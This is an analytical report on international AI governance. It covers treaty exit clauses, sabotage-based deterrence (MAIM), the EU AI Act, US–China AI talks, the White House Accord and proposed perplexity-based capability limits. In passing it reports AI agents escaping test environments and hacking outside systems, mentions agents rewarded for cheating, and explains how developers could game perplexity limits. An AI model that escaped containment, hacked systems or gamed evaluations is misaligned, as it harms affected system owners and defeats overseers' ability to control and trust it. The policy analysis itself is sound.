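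A good condition for relaxing the limits should track the danger, be easy to check, leave governments some control and have a successful precedent. These aims conflict. The end of a fixed period is easy to check, but the danger may be just as great by then, and companies could spend the time preparing to race as soon as the limits are relaxed. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its verdict. Members could instead wait for a period without AI accidents. However, someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident, and good behaviour by restricted systems would be weak evidence of how more powerful ones would behave.

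Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions later. The limits would apply from the start, for five years, while a new organisation worked out what would make further development safe. Its conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

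Five years may be too short. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, which could take decades. Finke's proposal also depends on whether the limits lapse or continue when members can't agree on an extension. If they lapse, the most impatient member can end them for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse, and if they continue, the most cautious member can keep them in place.

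Under the exit clause, a country could also prepare chips and researchers while obeying an AI agreement, then give notice and start racing four months later. North Korea similarly acquired nuclear technology as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before leaving it. The notice would warn the other members, but Gan's estimates of the response window suggest that they might have little time to spare.

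### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of enforcement that doesn't need a treaty. They expect a country that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to sabotage the rival's project. The country might first interfere secretly with training, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or attack other targets. If both countries expect this, neither should start such a project. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

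The two differ in an important way. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a first strike that has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Success is worth V, failure brings damage D, and the attempt costs I. Striking pays only if

πV > (1 − π)D + I

With a 10% chance of success, damage of 100 and a cost of 1, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no such second strike, so nothing deters the leader from finishing, and any sabotage would have to happen before the race ended. Fearon would reply that a nuclear-armed loser could still retaliate and would therefore have less need for sabotage.

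MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to avoid it, and the threatening country must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. The threatening country must also have both the means and the will to act. Finally, the threat must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

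**Are the red lines visible?** Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI objects that laboratories approach this point gradually, so a rival may never see a clear moment to act. A country would also need inspections to know when the line had been crossed, but under MAIM the threat of sabotage is what persuades the rival to allow them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can work. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid.

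Vagueness works better for an attack on a power grid, which everyone would notice, than for a change in how a laboratory does its research. MIRI suggests a limit on the size of data centres. Breaches would be much easier to see, but the limit would also restrict many harmless uses of AI.

Sabotage can delay an AI project more easily than it can end one. Frontier data centres are exposed because they are large, hot and hard to put underground, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider most laboratories' security remarkably lax. But MIRI estimates that the Stuxnet malware probably affected only 11% of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could have reached, and developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. If a project lost a third of its working time to sabotage, 18 months of work would take 27 months. If two rival countries slowed each other's projects by this much, the leader would still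 finish first.

Delay alone may not deter a country from trying to build superintelligence. Suppose the country would gain 10 from success and lose 1 from failure, and that sabotage makes the attempt fail with probability q. Its expected gain from trying is 10(1 − q) − q, so sabotage deters it only if q is above 91%. If the attacker also threatens punishment that raises the loss from failure to 10, q only has to be above 50%. A country unsure of its ability to stop a project would therefore be tempted to threaten much wider attacks.

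Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection and makes the most dangerous methods less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that sabotage might buy time, but they expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make large data centres unnecessary, which would leave saboteurs without obvious targets.

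**Could it escalate?** As laboratories improve their defences against hackers, missiles may become the only effective threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a country firing at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there. They also note that the threat works only if both governments already take superintelligence seriously. A leader who regarded it as science fiction might ignore the warnings and then treat the attack as unprovoked.

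Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would reduce them. They are right that countries might attack each other's projects even without a theory of deterrence. But a government that adopts the theory has to prepare attacks and convince rivals that it would carry them out, which could start a crisis. MAIM also discourages laboratories from protecting themselves so well that rivals feel threatened. Weaker protection would make it easier for spies and criminals to steal the laboratories' models.

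No such system is in place yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a national deterrence strategy among the measures the United States still needs, with a public warning to other countries and a more detailed secret plan. Threats of sabotage between the United States and China would be safest if they supported an agreement with inspections, which would give both sides better information and a way to settle disputes before anyone attacked. A joint threat by the two against a country outside their agreement would be more believable, because few other countries could retaliate on the same scale. Russia could retaliate on that scale, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia, with nuclear weapons but a weak AI programme, might prefer war to being left behind.

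## What governments and companies have agreed on AI

Governments and companies have made many promises about AI since 2023, but few are legally binding. It helps to judge a promise's strength by whom it binds, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens if it is broken.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | To what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–26 | Nobody in law | Shared statements about AI | Nobody | Nothing |
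| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies, by their own promise | Setting limits on risk and staying within them | Mostly the companies | Bad publicity |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Members, through reports to one another | No penalty |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Nobody | Yearly reports and meetings | Nobody | Nothing |
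| EU AI Act, enforced on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Companies offering these models in the EU | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most capable models | European Commission | Fines and limits on sale |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, politically | Exchanging views and setting up a channel | Nobody | Nothing |
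| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies, "morally" | Four layers of controls and audits | Company teams, outside auditors and board committees | Nothing |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November 2026 | Nobody yet | Showing adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Undecided | Undecided |

### Agreements among many states

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but set no limits on them.

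More countries attended later summits, but the discussions focused less on catastrophic risks. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives.

Companies made the most specific promise at any of these meetings. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. But each company sets its own level and can easily revise a promise of this kind, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pause commitment in 2026.

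The United Nations set up a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence but can't inspect a company or tell a government what to do, and neither body deals with military AI. The panel could still be useful, because two rivals who agree about the risk of losing control of AI are more likely to hold back. But the United States, which has the most advanced AI, may ignore the panel's findings. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 with 117 votes in favour, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

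In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies don't dominate. If the group gives its members better access to AI, China might later use it to bring them into an agreement on limits. So far, though, it adds another rival forum.

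The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, open to countries outside Europe. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, but China hasn't signed. The convention protects people from harms such as discrimination by AI systems. It exempts national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research and development. Each government can also choose how to apply it to private companies. The convention would do little to prevent a catastrophe, which it wasn't designed to do.

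### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act is the only arrangement in the table under which an outside authority can punish an AI developer. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

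The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Commission can also apply them to a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, such as Kimi K2.5, if it is as capable as the models above it.

Companies also have to report serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed gives developers five days to tell the Commission about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. By comparison, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach four weeks after recording it.

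Three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion at the rate it was earning in August. The law uses the previous financial year's turnover, so a fast-growing company would pay much less. A developer that expected a far larger reward might accept the fine. Losing its European customers would hurt more, but a company that cared only about reaching superintelligence first could leave the European market and continue development.

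The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, because both companies had disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

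The companies may have a good legal defence. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover the incidents. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, and that a test meets that description once the model breaks into somebody else's computers. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate the models that Europeans buy but not the more capable ones that developers are still testing, even though a loss of control could begin with either.

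### What the United States and China put in writing

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

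Both governments then published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side. The two passages are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording closely. The two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

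Neither passage commits either country to limiting anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear how serious an incident would have to be to qualify, or what each side would tell the other. Without clear rules, a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could decide that it didn't qualify.

The texts differ slightly. The White House expected the next meeting "by November", while the Chinese text has "in November". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, even in the name of the dialogue. The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it shows that one government's account of a deal is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

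Trump's public remarks were much less cooperative than the text of the agreement. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Within hours Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for AI to remain under human control. The White House published the agreement the next day. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a further refusal on 2 October.

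The two governments had promised only to talk, so Trump's remarks broke no written promise. But an incident channel works only if officials trust what they hear through it, and a president who dismisses cooperation makes that trust harder to build.

### What officials said in Shenzhen

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, but reports that both sides agreed on a planned "action plan" for the wider relationship. It mentions no agreement on military AI and no progress on the incident channel.

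Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that he feared regulation would hamper innovation. But he also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

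Bessent made the most important claim the next day, in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

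The first version would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the other two might allow it once a person had launched the operation. None defines "involved", so an officer who has five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might count as involved.

| Claimed agreement | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Talks on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments' September texts |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September texts |
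| Calling AI "super intelligence" | The White House's account only |
| The need for "joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks in November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken remarks in November |

No written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer promise when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments' written accounts of that meeting affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

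Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put Bessent's claim in writing. Their armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Here the phrase means AI in general. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

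1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

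In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had already promised the Biden administration to have outsiders test their models before release. Commitments that cover training are more valuable, because a model can escape or do damage long before its release.

The board committee could also be valuable. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who had received the same warnings might have insisted on action, but they answer to the company's owners, who also want it to beat its rivals.

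The accord is weakest on standards and penalties. The companies will meet regularly to set the standards, so the auditors may end up checking the companies against their own rules. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

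It also leaves out every Chinese developer and sets no limit on capability or on speed, which is why Gan expects only modest results.

### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei had asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown. Neither government welcomed the idea. Trump called fears of AI wiping out humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Beijing suspected a plan to help the United States. Each government thought a slowdown would favour its rival, as the theory of relative gains would predict.

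On 23 September Amodei offered the UN Security Council a more gradual plan. Countries would begin with something everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check one another's promises, and finally a worldwide alert system. A treaty already bans the weapons themselves, so the first step should be easy but would add little protection. Checking promises is the hard part. At the same meeting Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

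On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits would change over time. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

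Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word (in practice, often a piece of a word). If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

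If a language model gives four words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement would set a minimum perplexity, and a laboratory would have to show its safeguards before going below it.

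The measure has the advantage of being a single number that an outside evaluator could calculate on texts the developer had never seen. Because it measures the finished model, it would also go out of date more slowly than a limit on training compute.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

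**A text-prediction score misses much of what makes models capable.** Of two models that predict text equally well, one may be far better at writing software or running a long project because its developer trained it on those tasks or gave it better tools. The score is also a poor guide to how a model's abilities compare with people's. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted text better than people did, so somebody would still have to work out which dangerous abilities go with which score.

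**Developers could manipulate perplexity scores.** Suppose a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Its developer could adjust it to give that word a probability of 1/4 and every other word less than 1/4. Its perplexity would double to 4, but its answers would stay the same whenever it chose the likeliest word. An evaluator who saw only the scores might miss the change, though one who could inspect the model might notice it.

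A limit on perplexity would push laboratories to compete through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model more capable without improving its predictions, so the limit would not restrict it. The shift could make AI more dangerous if Bengio is right that automated graders have been rewarding agents for cheating.

These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but shared limits could still work. Laboratories could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, biology and AI research, and let evaluators add new tests as old ones stopped being useful. Passing a limit would then require evidence from all the tests. The combination would be harder to game but also harder to agree on, because every laboratory would prefer tests on which its own models looked harmless.

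Altman and Brockman also have not yet answered the last two of the four questions, which are who would decide whether safeguards are adequate and what penalty a laboratory would face for going ahead when they are not. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they might need the government's permission. An agreement among American laboratories alone would restrain the leaders while leaving Chinese developers free to catch up.

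### Which harms could these arrangements prevent?

The AI Act and the White House Accord both push developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This testing makes an attack harder for a small group that relies on a company's own service. It does much less to prevent attacks using open-weight models, because the Commission could order a model off the European market but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Neither arrangement controls equipment or synthetic DNA, and the attackers could live in a country that neither covers.

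**Loss of control.** The accord covers models in training, when this danger may begin, but only the AI Act is legally binding, and it may not cover them. Together they could make an accident like the Hugging Face attack less likely and easier to catch early. They would not stop a developer from building a system too powerful to contain, because neither sets a capability level at which development must stop. The proposed limits might prevent this if laboratories in both countries accepted them and outsiders could enforce them.

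No existing arrangement would do much to prevent **domination**. The AI Act and the UN bodies exclude military uses, the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defence, and the accord doesn't restrain the government that sponsored it. Shared limits on capability would help by keeping any one country from getting too far ahead, but only if they also covered secret government projects. The board committees might make it harder for one executive to seize control of a company's AI, though this isn't their purpose.

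The talks between the United States and China are most useful against the risk of a strike by a fearful rival. Human involvement in military decisions would reduce the danger of a "flash war" between automated systems if it gave people time to think, but it would not stop leaders who had already decided to attack.

The incident channel could prevent a different mistake, that of treating an accident as an attack. If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government was responsible, and an early warning through the channel could explain what had happened. But Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about. A developer may be slow to notice one, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach, and under the accord companies report to their own boards, not to the officials who would have to warn Beijing.
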